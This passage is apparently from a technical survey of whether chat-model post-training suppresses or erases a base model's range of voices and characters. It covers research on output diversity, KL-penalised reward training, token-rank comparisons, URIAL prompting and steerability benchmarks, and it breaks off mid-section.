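# Recovering a base model's range of characters from a chat model

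## Base models, chat models and what recovering character range means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train a chat assistant such as ChatGPT in two phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, such as a sermon, a forum argument or a thriller. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model, which answers in a helpful and fairly uniform voice.

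A base model can write convincingly as many different people. A chat model does so less readily, which is a problem for anyone who wants it to stand in for survey respondents, play the user in a test of another model, or write fiction in more than one style. Researchers have tried to recover the lost range with prompts, changes to the network's internal activity, and further training. Their attempts also provide evidence about what post-training does. The suppression hypothesis is that post-training leaves the other characters intact in the network and only makes them improbable. The transformation hypothesis is that it alters or erases what the network needs to produce them, so the model has to be trained to produce them again.

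### From pretraining to a chat model

During pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token of real text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) to make the token that actually came next more probable. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers publish checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, from every stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) use the Olmo 3 family to trace where the variety in a model's answers disappears. They report that the main pretraining run covered 6 trillion tokens.

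Everything after that is fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing network on a smaller, more selective dataset. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but changes the text, so that the network learns to predict good answers to prompts. The reasoning variant of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million such examples, all written by two other language models. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which response a person would prefer, then adjust the chat model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. The Olmo 3 reasoning variant used roughly 200,000 pairs. A last round of reinforcement learning often replaces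 human preference with a result that a program can check, such as the right answer to a sum. Olmo 3's developers used about 105,000 prompts for this round.

These amounts are tiny next to pretraining, but that is weak evidence of suppression, because each example adjusts the same weights that pretraining set.

In-context examples don't change the model's weights, and their effect ends with the conversation. For example, a user might paste ten letters by one writer into the prompt and leave room for the model to write an eleventh.

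Why should a next-token predictor be able to write that eleventh letter? Nobody labels pretraining text with the speaker's age, temper or aims, but a network that picks up on them predicts the next word better. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, therefore describe a base model as a mixture of speakers. Write u for the next utterance, c for the text so far and z for the unstated traits and moods of whoever is speaking. Human dialogue then follows

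p(u|c) = Σ p(u|c, z) · p(z|c), summed over all possible speakers z,

and pretraining pushes the model towards that distribution. With little context, p(z|c) spreads over many speakers. A few lines from one person concentrate it, and Kang and colleagues call this "binding" the model to a persona. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) offers a homelier picture, the game of twenty questions. A chat model that plays the answering side need not have settled on an object. At each turn there is a set of objects consistent with the answers so far, and each new answer shrinks it. Characters work the same way, with the caveat that the comparison does not imply a list of characters stored somewhere inside the network.

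Kang and colleagues argue that in a chat model, the personality part of z hardly depends on c any more, so the same speaker appears whatever the context. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. They tested seven pairs, each made up of a base model and the chat model trained from it. The base models had about the same perplexity on human dialogue as on their own output. The chat models had very low perplexity on their own output and markedly higher perplexity on human text. So post-training did make human speech less probable, which is consistent with both hypotheses.

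### What can narrow

A model's character range is the set of speakers, voices and viewpoints it can produce convincingly, and how readily it produces each. The range can narrow in three ways. The default character, which is the one the model produces when the prompt doesn't specify any, can become less varied. Steerability can decline, so that the model is less faithful to a character the prompt describes or gives examples of. The model can also lose the knowledge it needs to portray someone, such as which opinions they hold and which phrases they use.

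The example of a temperance campaigner of the 1890s shows the difference between a chat model's default, its steerability and its knowledge. If a user asks about pub opening hours without mentioning the campaigner, a mild and balanced answer shows only the model's default. If the user asks for the campaigner's view and gets a measured modern essay that opens with "Brethren", steerability has failed. If the user shows the model two letters, asks which one the campaigner wrote and gets the wrong answer, the model may have lost the knowledge itself, but a strong enough pull towards one kind of answer could also cause the mistake.

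In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish what a model does by default from how well it can be steered, and a loss in one doesn't imply a loss in the other. In their example, a recipe assistant may suggest meat dishes by default without harm, as long as it switches when it learns that the user is vegan. Where steering fails, they ask whether the model can't identify the response that fits the requested view or won't give it. Much of the older evidence about narrowing concerns only defaults. Developers often intend a narrow default, and a narrow default is very little evidence of whether the model can still produce other characters.

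### A measured case: fiction

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the narrowing stage by stage. They took 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from a set of writing workshops (*Tell Me a Story*) and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of its length and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model write the rest, five times per cut. The checkpoints were the base model and the successive versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They used the human author's ending as the baseline for comparison.

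They scored three properties. For theme, they measured how far the topic jumps from one sentence to the next, and how uneven those jumps are: a story that dwells on something and then lurches elsewhere scores high. For emotion, a classifier gave each sentence a label. For style, they measured how much the writing varies from one story to another, relative to the human endings. The results for *The New Yorker*:

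| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

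The base model is a poor substitute for a human writer because it produces more than twice the human share of conflict and its style varies more widely. Post-training reduces both to below human levels.

The chat checkpoints' narrow range is more than a default, because they wrote much the same way for all three collections despite being given between 40 and 90 per cent of each story and an explicit instruction to keep its tone, style and voice. In the human endings, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least charged collections, compared with 3.3 points in the RLVR checkpoint's endings.

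Some of the drop in stylistic variation comes from how the models were tested, not from training. The base model received only the raw story, while the others received an instruction in chat format. When Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instruction as plain text, its variation in style on *New Yorker* stories fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70, without any change to the weights. (The baseline is lower than in the table because they recomputed it on matched stories.) The figure for RLVR was 0.37, so training narrowed the style further, but by far less than the raw comparison suggests. The instruction explains less of the change in the other two properties. It reduced the base model's combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity from 79.0 to 68.9 per cent, still far above RLVR's 20.7, and made its topic jumps slightly more uneven.

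The emotional flattening also appears in base and chat versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, in every collection. The pattern is less regular for style. In Llama, stylistic variation rose after post-training for the two amateur collections. No readers judged the stories, and Li and colleagues describe only where the outputs sit, making no claim about the mechanism. A network would give these numbers whether it had lost the *New Yorker* voices or still carried every one at very low probability.

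### What reward training would do in the ideal case

Theory makes a prediction about one part of post-training, but stating it requires a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The usual measure is the KL divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero when p and q are identical. Researchers also compute it token by token to see where in a text a chat model's predictions differ from its base model's.

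In RLHF, developers commonly maximise reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the model they started with. In the notation of Dierking and colleagues, the penalty has weight 1/β, so a larger β means a looser leash. If training could reach the exact optimum, the result for a prompt x and response y would be

p(y|x) ∝ p_base(y|x) · exp(β·r(x, y)),

where r is the reward and ∝ means "proportional to": one rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. (Their β is the penalty itself, so in their version it divides the reward.) Without the penalty, they show, the optimum puts all its probability on the single best-rewarded response, or on several if they tie.

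Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, one from a character and one from the assistant. The base model gives the character's reply a probability of 20 per cent and the assistant's 80 per cent, and the assistant's reply earns 1 more unit of reward. At β = 5, the odds of the assistant's reply rise by a factor of exp(5), about 148, and the probability of the character's reply falls to about 0.17 per cent. At β = 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability falls to about 0.001 per cent, or one sample in 88,000. By then the character has practically vanished, but dividing each reply's probability by its own exp(βr) and rescaling restores the 20 per cent at either value of β.

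The ideal chat model therefore suppresses characters without removing them, because training only multiplies the base probabilities. Whatever the base model could produce keeps some probability, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a formal corollary. Characters with equal reward keep their proportions to one another, and a prompt that favours a character still makes it more likely. If a better prompt raises the probability of the character's reply to 99 per cent in the base model while the reward gap stays at 1, the ideal chat model gives that reply a probability of about 40 per cent at β = 5, but only 0.45 per cent at β = 10. If the reward model doesn't score the character lower when a user has asked for it, the gap closes and training doesn't reduce steerability.

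Real training differs from this picture. The formula covers only reward training under a KL penalty. The optimum for SFT on a single target answer gives that answer all the probability. When reward training follows SFT, the "base" in the formula is the model after SFT, so undoing the reward training would recover that model, not the pretrained one.

The KL penalty may also be missing, as Karouzos and colleagues report for Olmo 3's last reinforcement-learning stage. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that outputs keep getting less varied without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy. It is unclear how much the penalty matters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which takes the belief-update reading seriously, notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping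 training early.

Even where there is a penalty, it does little to preserve rare characters. In the example above, the KL divergence of the trained model from the base is 0.213 at β = 5 and 0.223 at β = 10, and it would still be only 0.223 if the character disappeared. The penalty averages over what the trained model produces, so a reply that the model has stopped producing barely affects the average. With the two distributions swapped, the divergence would be 0.78 at β = 5 and 1.78 at β = 10, and infinite if the character disappeared. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports an experiment on this difference using a model built to solve database problems in five styles. After training with the usual penalty, most of the model's outputs were in a single style, and the swapped version considerably reduced this loss of variety. Unless one style earned more reward, the formula would have left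 the five in their original proportions.

The most important objection here is that a real network computes its answers to every prompt from the same weights. The formula treats each prompt separately, as though the model were a giant table and training could edit one row at a time. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, in which case training finds some approximation. An update that makes the temperance campaigner less likely to answer a question about pubs may also change how the network handles hymns, or Victorian prose generally. This kind of spillover does happen. When Dierking and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions about some areas of life, the models' answers also shifted on areas that the training had left out. But spillover could damage what the network knows about the campaigner, or it could just spread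 the same suppression over more prompts, and observing it doesn't show which has happened.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If chat training only suppresses characters, a small intervention should be enough to bring them back, even if it contains no information about them. A method that makes the model less of an assistant in general should return characters the method never mentioned, in roughly the same proportions and detail as in the base model. The chat model should also recognise a character's words even when it rarely produces them.

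If transformation is right, prompts should produce only the assistant imitating other characters. Retraining should bring back the characters in the retraining data and few others. It should also either need a lot of data or fall short of what the base model could do.

A character that doesn't appear in a thousand samples may still have a probability of 0.001 per cent, so its absence is weak evidence that it was erased. Recovering a character after long retraining is equally weak evidence that it was there all along. The answer may also differ from case to case, since the same post-training run could suppress a swearing sailor and garble a minor dialect.

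Five questions help to sort the evidence, and they apply to every case.

1. Does the experiment start from the chat model? Work on a base model can show how easily the assistant appears. It cannot show that the change is reversible.

2. What information does the intervention supply? A one-line prompt says almost nothing about how a character talks, so whatever detail comes out was already in the network. Ten thousand of the character's letters could have taught it from nothing.

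3. Does one behaviour return, or the range? A chat model that stops refusing a certain kind of request has regained one behaviour. It may well go on speaking in the assistant's voice while it complies.

4. Is there a matched base model to compare with? Recovery means a measured return towards the base model, and this can differ from sounding more human. In the fiction study, a chat model that rose from 7.7 per cent conflict to the human 20 would look like a success and would still be far from the base model's 46.7.

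5. What would the same intervention cost or achieve from base weights? Suppose that training on a set of human conversations turns a chat model into a good imitator of people. If the same training gets a base model further, then post-training left something behind that the new data did not undo. If the two finish level, the chat model has lost nothing that this amount of data could not put back, but it remains open whether the data uncovered the old characters or taught them afresh. The amount of data each model needed along the way would help to decide.

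## Prompting a base model to act as the assistant

The least invasive way to change a model's voice is to change its prompt. The best-known work of this kind did the reverse of recovery: in 2023, researchers tried to get the chat assistant out of base models with a prompt alone, and largely succeeded. Their experiments are good evidence that the assistant was already available in the base model, but very weak evidence about what post-training does to the base model's other characters. They don't establish that post-training hardly changes the network, or that all those characters are still in the chat model.

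The idea behind them is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023) after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 example answers and getting a strong assistant. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for post-training) mainly teaches it which of its many formats to use with users. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing the predictions of base models and their post-trained versions token by token.

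### Ranking the assistant's words

Their test compares a base model with the chat model trained from it. The chat model answers a question by greedy decoding, always outputting its most probable next token. For each token in the reply, the researchers then give the base model the question and the reply before that token, and the base model ranks every possible next token by probability. The position is unshifted if the chat model's token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks fourth or lower.

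For example, when asked who created Superman, Llama 2 Chat named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", the chat model gave "artists" a probability of 48 per cent and "writers" 45 per cent. The base model gave "writers" 58 per cent and "artists" 13 per cent. "Artists" ranked third in the base model, so the position is marginal and the two models' predictions differ little.

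Over 1,000 test instructions, 77.7 per cent of the tokens in the replies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2 per cent were in its top three. Lin and colleagues ran the same test on two chat models that had only had SFT: Vicuna, built on Llama 2, and Mistral's 7B instruct model. They put the shifted share at 5 to 7 per cent across the three pairs. (The Llama 2 average leaves 7.8 per cent, and their conclusion gives the range as 5 to 8.)

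Most of the shifted tokens are stylistic. "Thank", "Hello", "Great", "However", "sorry" and "cannot" appear often, as do "Here", which tends to open a list, and the first token of "Remember", which tends to open a closing reminder. Facts appear mostly at unshifted positions. In a reply about a dog breed, for example, the word "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were unshifted. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model answered fluently on its own.

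The difference also shrinks as the reply goes on. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions falls, and the base model's probability for the chat model's token rises, sometimes almost to 1 by the end. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's token ranks better than fifth on average in the base model's predictions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports the same decline between a base model and an instruct model.

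Lin and colleagues take this fading as further evidence that alignment is superficial. However, a base model would probably do the same with any speaker who is consistent enough. Forty tokens of cheerful numbered advice leave little doubt about who is talking. Forty tokens from a swearing sailor would do as much for the sailor. So the fading may show only that base models are good at continuing in whatever voice they are given. (A later section looks at how the difference fades in safety replies.)

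The percentages are also only a rough measure of the effect of training. The chat model received its official template, including a system prompt (standing instructions at the top of the conversation) about being helpful and safe, while the base model received a bare question-and-answer layout. Some of the shift towards "sorry" and "cannot" may therefore come from the instructions rather than from training.

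Comparing ranks can also miss a change in probability. If both models rank the same token first, the position counts as unshifted, even if that token's probability rose from 30 per cent to nearly 100. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports this kind of concentration in the 31-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 4, which puts 99.5 per cent of its probability on a single first token when it answers maths problems. The base model's distribution is much more spread out. Accuracy doesn't seem to explain the concentration, because the chat model did almost as well when the researchers forced it to start with a less likely token.

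How much a model's predictions shift also depends on the kind of post-training. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. The predictions were almost identical at more than 83 per cent of positions after one training method and at more than 98 per cent after another. SFT on the same base model changed the predictions at far more positions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and *The Imitation Game* (2026) find the same contrast between the two kinds of training. All three papers concern reasoning, so they don't show that RLHF changes a model's voice as little.

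In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) repeated the ranking on pairs of base and chat models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo families, with base models of up to 70 billion parameters. They found that base models tend to be uncertain at the positions where chat models differ from them. On maths problems, the top tokens of the Llama 2 70B base and chat models differed more than 90 per cent of the time when the base model gave its top token a probability below 10 per cent. One would expect this if the base model spreads its probability at those points over many possible continuations and chat training picks one of them.

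### URIAL

If the difference comes down to a few phrases, a prompt should be able to supply them. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), which is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every question. It opens with a system prompt that describes the text below as a list of conversations between a person and a helpful, respectful and honest AI assistant. Three questions with answers follow. The first question is how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer is a sympathetic refusal. The second is how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the third is about common types of renewable energy. The answers to these two have a greeting, a numbered list and a friendly closing line. The user's question goes at the end, and the base model writes the answer.

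Lin and colleagues tested this on 800 ordinary instructions and 200 that probe safety. GPT-4 scored the ordinary replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the others for safety. The averages over all six were:

| Base model | Question only | URIAL | Official chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
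| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Most of the improvement comes from the style of the examples. Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 with question-and-answer pairs in a plain style, and 3.72 with similar questions retrieved from a store of 800,000 pairs. Human judges compared 100 pairs of replies and called most of them ties (71 per cent for Mistral, 75 per cent for Llama 2 70B). In the rest, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the official chat model.

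A score of 4.74 against 4.67 looks like parity, but GPT-4's own replies only scored about 4.8, so the scale had little room left at the top. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used an established benchmark instead, MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 gives marks out of 10. They also had access to the base version of GPT-4. Some of their results:

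| Model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, tuned | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt beat tuning on the first reply for only two of the nine pairs compared, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which were in the original paper. It always lost on the second reply, partly because the prompt contains no follow-up questions. With two-turn examples, the second-reply score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the official chat model's 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping once there were 10 to 30.

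Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same data, using from 3 to 4,000 examples. With high-quality examples, the two performed almost equally well on the first reply, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. So a prompt can do roughly what light fine-tuning does for a single answer. The official chat models have had far more training than that, and it isn't clear how much of their advantage comes from manner and how much from new skills.

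The prompt accounts for less of the performance than the original scores suggest. With Lin and colleagues' decoding settings for URIAL (always take the top token, and penalise repetition), the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first reply with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. The examples mostly add a voice. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the questions from URIAL and left only the answers, the score barely changed (6.94 against 6.99). Swapping in answers to unrelated kinds of question, whose style didn't fit, lowered it to 4.13.

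The greedy decoding matters more than the scores for character range, because it gives only one reply per prompt and so hides the base model's variety.

### Can the base model produce the same replies?

A prompted base model could match the chat model's scores with quite different replies. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, therefore asked whether a base model can reproduce what the chat model writes. They tested 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on 434 short controversial questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 open requests for advice or opinion. They measured the similarity of two replies as the number of distinct word stems they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two replies by Llama 2 Chat to the same question score 0.36 on average for the controversial questions and 0.34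 for the open ones, so a base model that scores near those figures writes replies about as similar to the chat model's as the chat model's are to each other.

For each question, Lake and colleagues sampled five replies from the base model and kept the one closest to the chat model's reply. Using the chat model's own answers as the examples in the prompt increased the similarity, and choosing examples that resembled the question increased it further. The best prompt also included a GPT-4 summary of the reply that the base model was meant to reproduce, and it achieved similarities of 0.31 and 0.33.

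This test favors the base model because the prompt reveals much of the answer and a best-of-five score is compared with an average over pairs. Still, a summary doesn't contain a reply's full wording or layout, and GPT-4 judged that the base model often got both content and format right. On a scale from 0 to 2, its ratings averaged 1.73 for the 30 open questions and 1.40 for the 30 controversial ones. The base model does seem able to produce some of the assistant's typical replies.

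In the other half of the paper, the base model's replies to a controversial question overlapped much less with one another (0.17) than the chat model's did. Most of the base model's replies took one side, while the chat model's usually presented both and were much longer, averaging 412 words against 37. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers several. They found that the information that only the base model gave was mostly in replies that GPT-4 had rated unhelpful.

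That suggests chat models keep the information, but it also comes close to describing how they lose characters. Five samples from a base model might include a flat yes from a believer and a flat no from a sceptic. A chat reply that sets out both positions keeps their arguments but no longer speaks as either person. Lake and colleagues explicitly leave aside the related question of opinions tied to identity, and they warn against taking their result as proof that chat models handle diverse viewpoints well in other settings.

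### Measuring superficiality in bits

How little does post-training have to add before it counts as superficial? Until recently the hypothesis had no agreed answer, which made it hard to refute. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose program length as the measure. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

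C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ for free.

The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so the researchers search for short programs and report upper bounds. Each program consists of a Python script and any prompt, training examples or small set of extra weights it needs. The model compresses the text, so words to which it already assigns high probability take few bits.

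Some of the programs are tiny. The base versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 solve between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of grade-school maths problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raises the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. Instruction following, which is closer to what makes an assistant, takes larger programs. The models needed slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores, though that is still far less than the terabytes of pretraining text.

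Post-training greatly reduces the number of bits needed. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score and 25 million for instruction following, while the post-trained models gained little from anything beyond 10,000 bits. The post-training data included the training sets for both tests, which may explain part of the drop.

This definition partly answers earlier objections. Raghavendra and colleagues and Nathan Lambert had pointed out that scores keep rising with more fine-tuning, which seems odd if training only reveals what is already there. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the target score, because a short program can reach a good score while the last few points take a long one. Chen and colleagues had counted as superficial only what a model can gain from retraining its output layer, and found that this isn't enough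 for reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this method produces neither short programs nor high scores, and that superficial knowledge needn't be limited to what a single layer can learn.

The measure could also apply to characters, if someone can score the impersonation. Under the suppression hypothesis, a short program should get a chat model to play a character about as well as its base model can. If the chat model needs a far longer program than the base model to reach the same standard, that would favour transformation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared models before and after post-training on tasks it is meant to improve, such as maths and instruction following. For characters, it would be more informative to test something that post-training discourages.

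### From the assistant to everyone else

A shifted share of 6 per cent can make a reply far less probable under the base model than under the chat model, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose six tokens in a 100-token reply are shifted. If the base model gives each of the six a probability of 1 per cent, the chat model is almost certain of them, and the two models agree on the other 94, then the reply is less probable under the base model by a factor of about 100⁶, or 10¹².

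The 1 per cent is an assumption. A token in fourth place could have a probability of nearly 25 per cent, and if each of the six tokens had 10 per cent, the factor would be a million. Fourteen marginal tokens at 20 per cent each would multiply the factor by about another six billion if the chat model were certain of those as well. These figures are for one exact reply. The base model has many other ways to be polite, so it is much more likely to give some assistant-like reply than that exact one.

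The same difference looks small in bits, because picking out an event with a probability of 10⁻¹² takes about 40 bits, or five bytes. A short prompt can therefore make a base model act as the assistant, even if the model would almost never produce that reply unprompted. For the same reason, a low percentage of shifted tokens or a short program doesn't show that two models speak as similar characters. The temperance campaigner and the assistant, for example, could use most of the same articles, prepositions and facts about pubs.

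Token-swapping experiments confirm that changing a few tokens can greatly improve a base model's performance. Fei and colleagues inserted a word from a much smaller chat model whenever the probability of a large base model's top token fell below a set threshold. This affected about 10 per cent of tokens. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the Llama 2 70B base model scored 33.8 alone and 57.9 with the insertions, compared with 42.5 for the small chat model and 56.7 for the official 70B chat model. The Qwen Pilot Team similarly recovered the gains of reinforcement learning by inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions.

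In the reverse experiment, a small number of base-model tokens brought the trained model's maths performance down to the base level. This is one of the few results here that starts from a post-trained model, but it is weak evidence that the base model can be recovered, because a model can score lower at maths without having an intact base model inside it.

The other work all goes from the base model to the assistant, which is the main reason it can't settle the question about characters. Two chat models could write identical replies as the assistant even if training had left every other character intact at a very low probability in one model and destroyed them in the other. Lin and colleagues' procedure would give both models the same percentages, because the chat model contributes only its replies and the base model does all the ranking. URIAL and the prompts from Lake and colleagues would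 also give the same results for both, since they run on the base model.

The choice of text adds to the problem, because Lin and colleagues compare the models only on the assistant's responses, where one would expect the models to be most alike after the first few words. To learn about the campaigner, one would have the base model write her speech and see how the chat model ranks each word. The closest result so far is Kang and colleagues' finding that chat models assign markedly lower probability to human dialogue than to their own output.

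The work offers some indirect support for suppression. If the base model could already act as the assistant, training had little to add, and a small change might leave the rest of the network alone. But training can change more than it needs to, and Lin and colleagues give two examples that they interpret as forgetting. Mistral's instruct model told a user that Facebook had not changed its company name, while the base model with URIAL correctly answered that it had become Meta. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023), SFT on a large collection of instruction tasks cut a 13-billion-parameter Llama's score on a reasoning benchmark from 36.9 to 2.8. One wrong answer is weak evidence of forgetting, and a drop that steep could partly reflect a change in how the model formats its answers. Even so, the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning changes only style.

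Lake and colleagues suggest that a model has a capacity if a natural-language prompt can consistently evoke it. This is a reasonable standard, and they apply it to base models and the assistant. We can apply it to the campaigner by prompting the chat model and comparing its response with its base model's response to the same prompt.

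## Giving a chat model examples or a character to play

The most direct way to get another character from a chat model is to ask for one, either by describing the character or by giving examples of how they talk. If post-training only suppresses characters, a good enough prompt might bring them back. Experiments comparing chat models with their own base models suggest that prompting only partly does this. Chat models usually predict a particular person less well than their base models do when both are given examples from that person. They follow a description of a character more closely than their base models, but play the character with less variety.

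### Eliciting a skill and steering to a person

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt, capability elicitation and in-context steerability. In elicitation, the examples show the model which task to do, and it can already do that task. A few translated sentences, for instance, show that the task is translation, and each new sentence has a more or less correct answer. Steerability is needed when the examples are ten film ratings by one viewer, because general knowledge about films is not enough to predict what this viewer will think of the eleventh. The model has to allow for many kinds of viewer and narrow them down as the ratings come in. Playing a character from examples takes this kind of steerability.

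To measure it, Sorensen and colleagues compiled Spectrum Suite, which has more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many consist of one person's votes in online town halls, replies to opinion surveys, or judgements of whether a comment is hateful. Others consist of interchangeable texts, such as haikus, or random draws, such as flips of a biased coin. The researchers give the model a description of the task and some examples, all from the same person or process, and the model has to predict the next output. They measure its accuracy on tasks with a fixed set of answers, and its loss on all tasks. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real answer, so lower is better.

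The tests covered the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Each chat model was tried with three prompt formats, including the plain one used for the base models, and only its best result counted. Even so, accuracy was significantly lower after post-training in 35 of 76 comparisons, about the same in 33 and higher in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what chat models are trained on. On free text, the chat model's loss was worse in 117 of 144 comparisons, tied in 25 and better in 2.

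The chat models mostly kept their ordinary skills. On eight standard tests with right answers, run in the same way, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons, stayed level in 13 and fell in 2. (The published counts in both sets of accuracy results are one short of the total.) So the chat models can still learn from examples in general, but they have trouble when the examples should override what they would otherwise have answered.

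The chat model appears less damaged when judged by accuracy than by loss. In one task, the model sees up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and predicts the next. The base version of Gemma was right 42.1 per cent of the time and the chat version 40.4 per cent, but the loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. A model would have a loss of 1.50 if it gave every real answer a probability of 22 per cent, and 4.10 if it gave each one 1.7 per cent. The chat model picks the right answer nearly as often as the base model, but when it is wrong, it gives almost no probability to the person's real answer.

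The same thing happens across the five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues set aside for testing. On average, the chat models were only about 1 per cent less accurate than the base models, in relative terms, but their loss was more than twice as high. This is roughly what we would expect from suppression, with the network still extracting much the same information about the person but putting far too much probability on one answer. It is less clear that suppression explains the free-text results, which have no accuracy score for comparison.

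A chat model can be surprisingly bad at imitating another company's assistant, which suggests that chat models haven't lost only *human* voices. In one of the free-text tasks, the model sees several replies by another chatbot and has to predict that chatbot's next reply. Gemma's loss on this task rose from 125 in the base version to 259 in the chat version, a bigger relative increase than on opinions written by British residents (928 to 1,070).

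The damage to steerability also depends on the model, and some post-training recipes do much less of it than others. In Gemma and Qwen, post-training increased the loss in all 50 comparisons on tasks with fixed answers. In Llama, it increased the loss in 11 of 25, with 11 ties and 3 improvements.

### Continuing a conversation as the user

Survey answers are a narrow test of character, since very different people can all tick "quite happy". Kang and colleagues, whose formula treats a base model as a mixture of possible speakers, ran a test that comes closer to measuring voice. They used conversations from five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of real chats with AI assistants (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets of task-oriented dialogues in which people book restaurants or plan a trip (MultiWOZ and DialOp). They cut each conversation off before a human turn and had the models write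 that turn eight times.

Their main measure of realism is MAUVE, which compares two collections of texts without pairing them up. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and an algorithm sorts all the texts into clusters. The score is near 1 if human and model texts fall into the clusters in the same proportions. It drops if the model misses clusters that people use, and also if it fills clusters that people rarely use. For variety, Kang and colleagues use the Vendi score, which estimates how many of the eight continuations are really different in meaning. Some of the results on Reddit:

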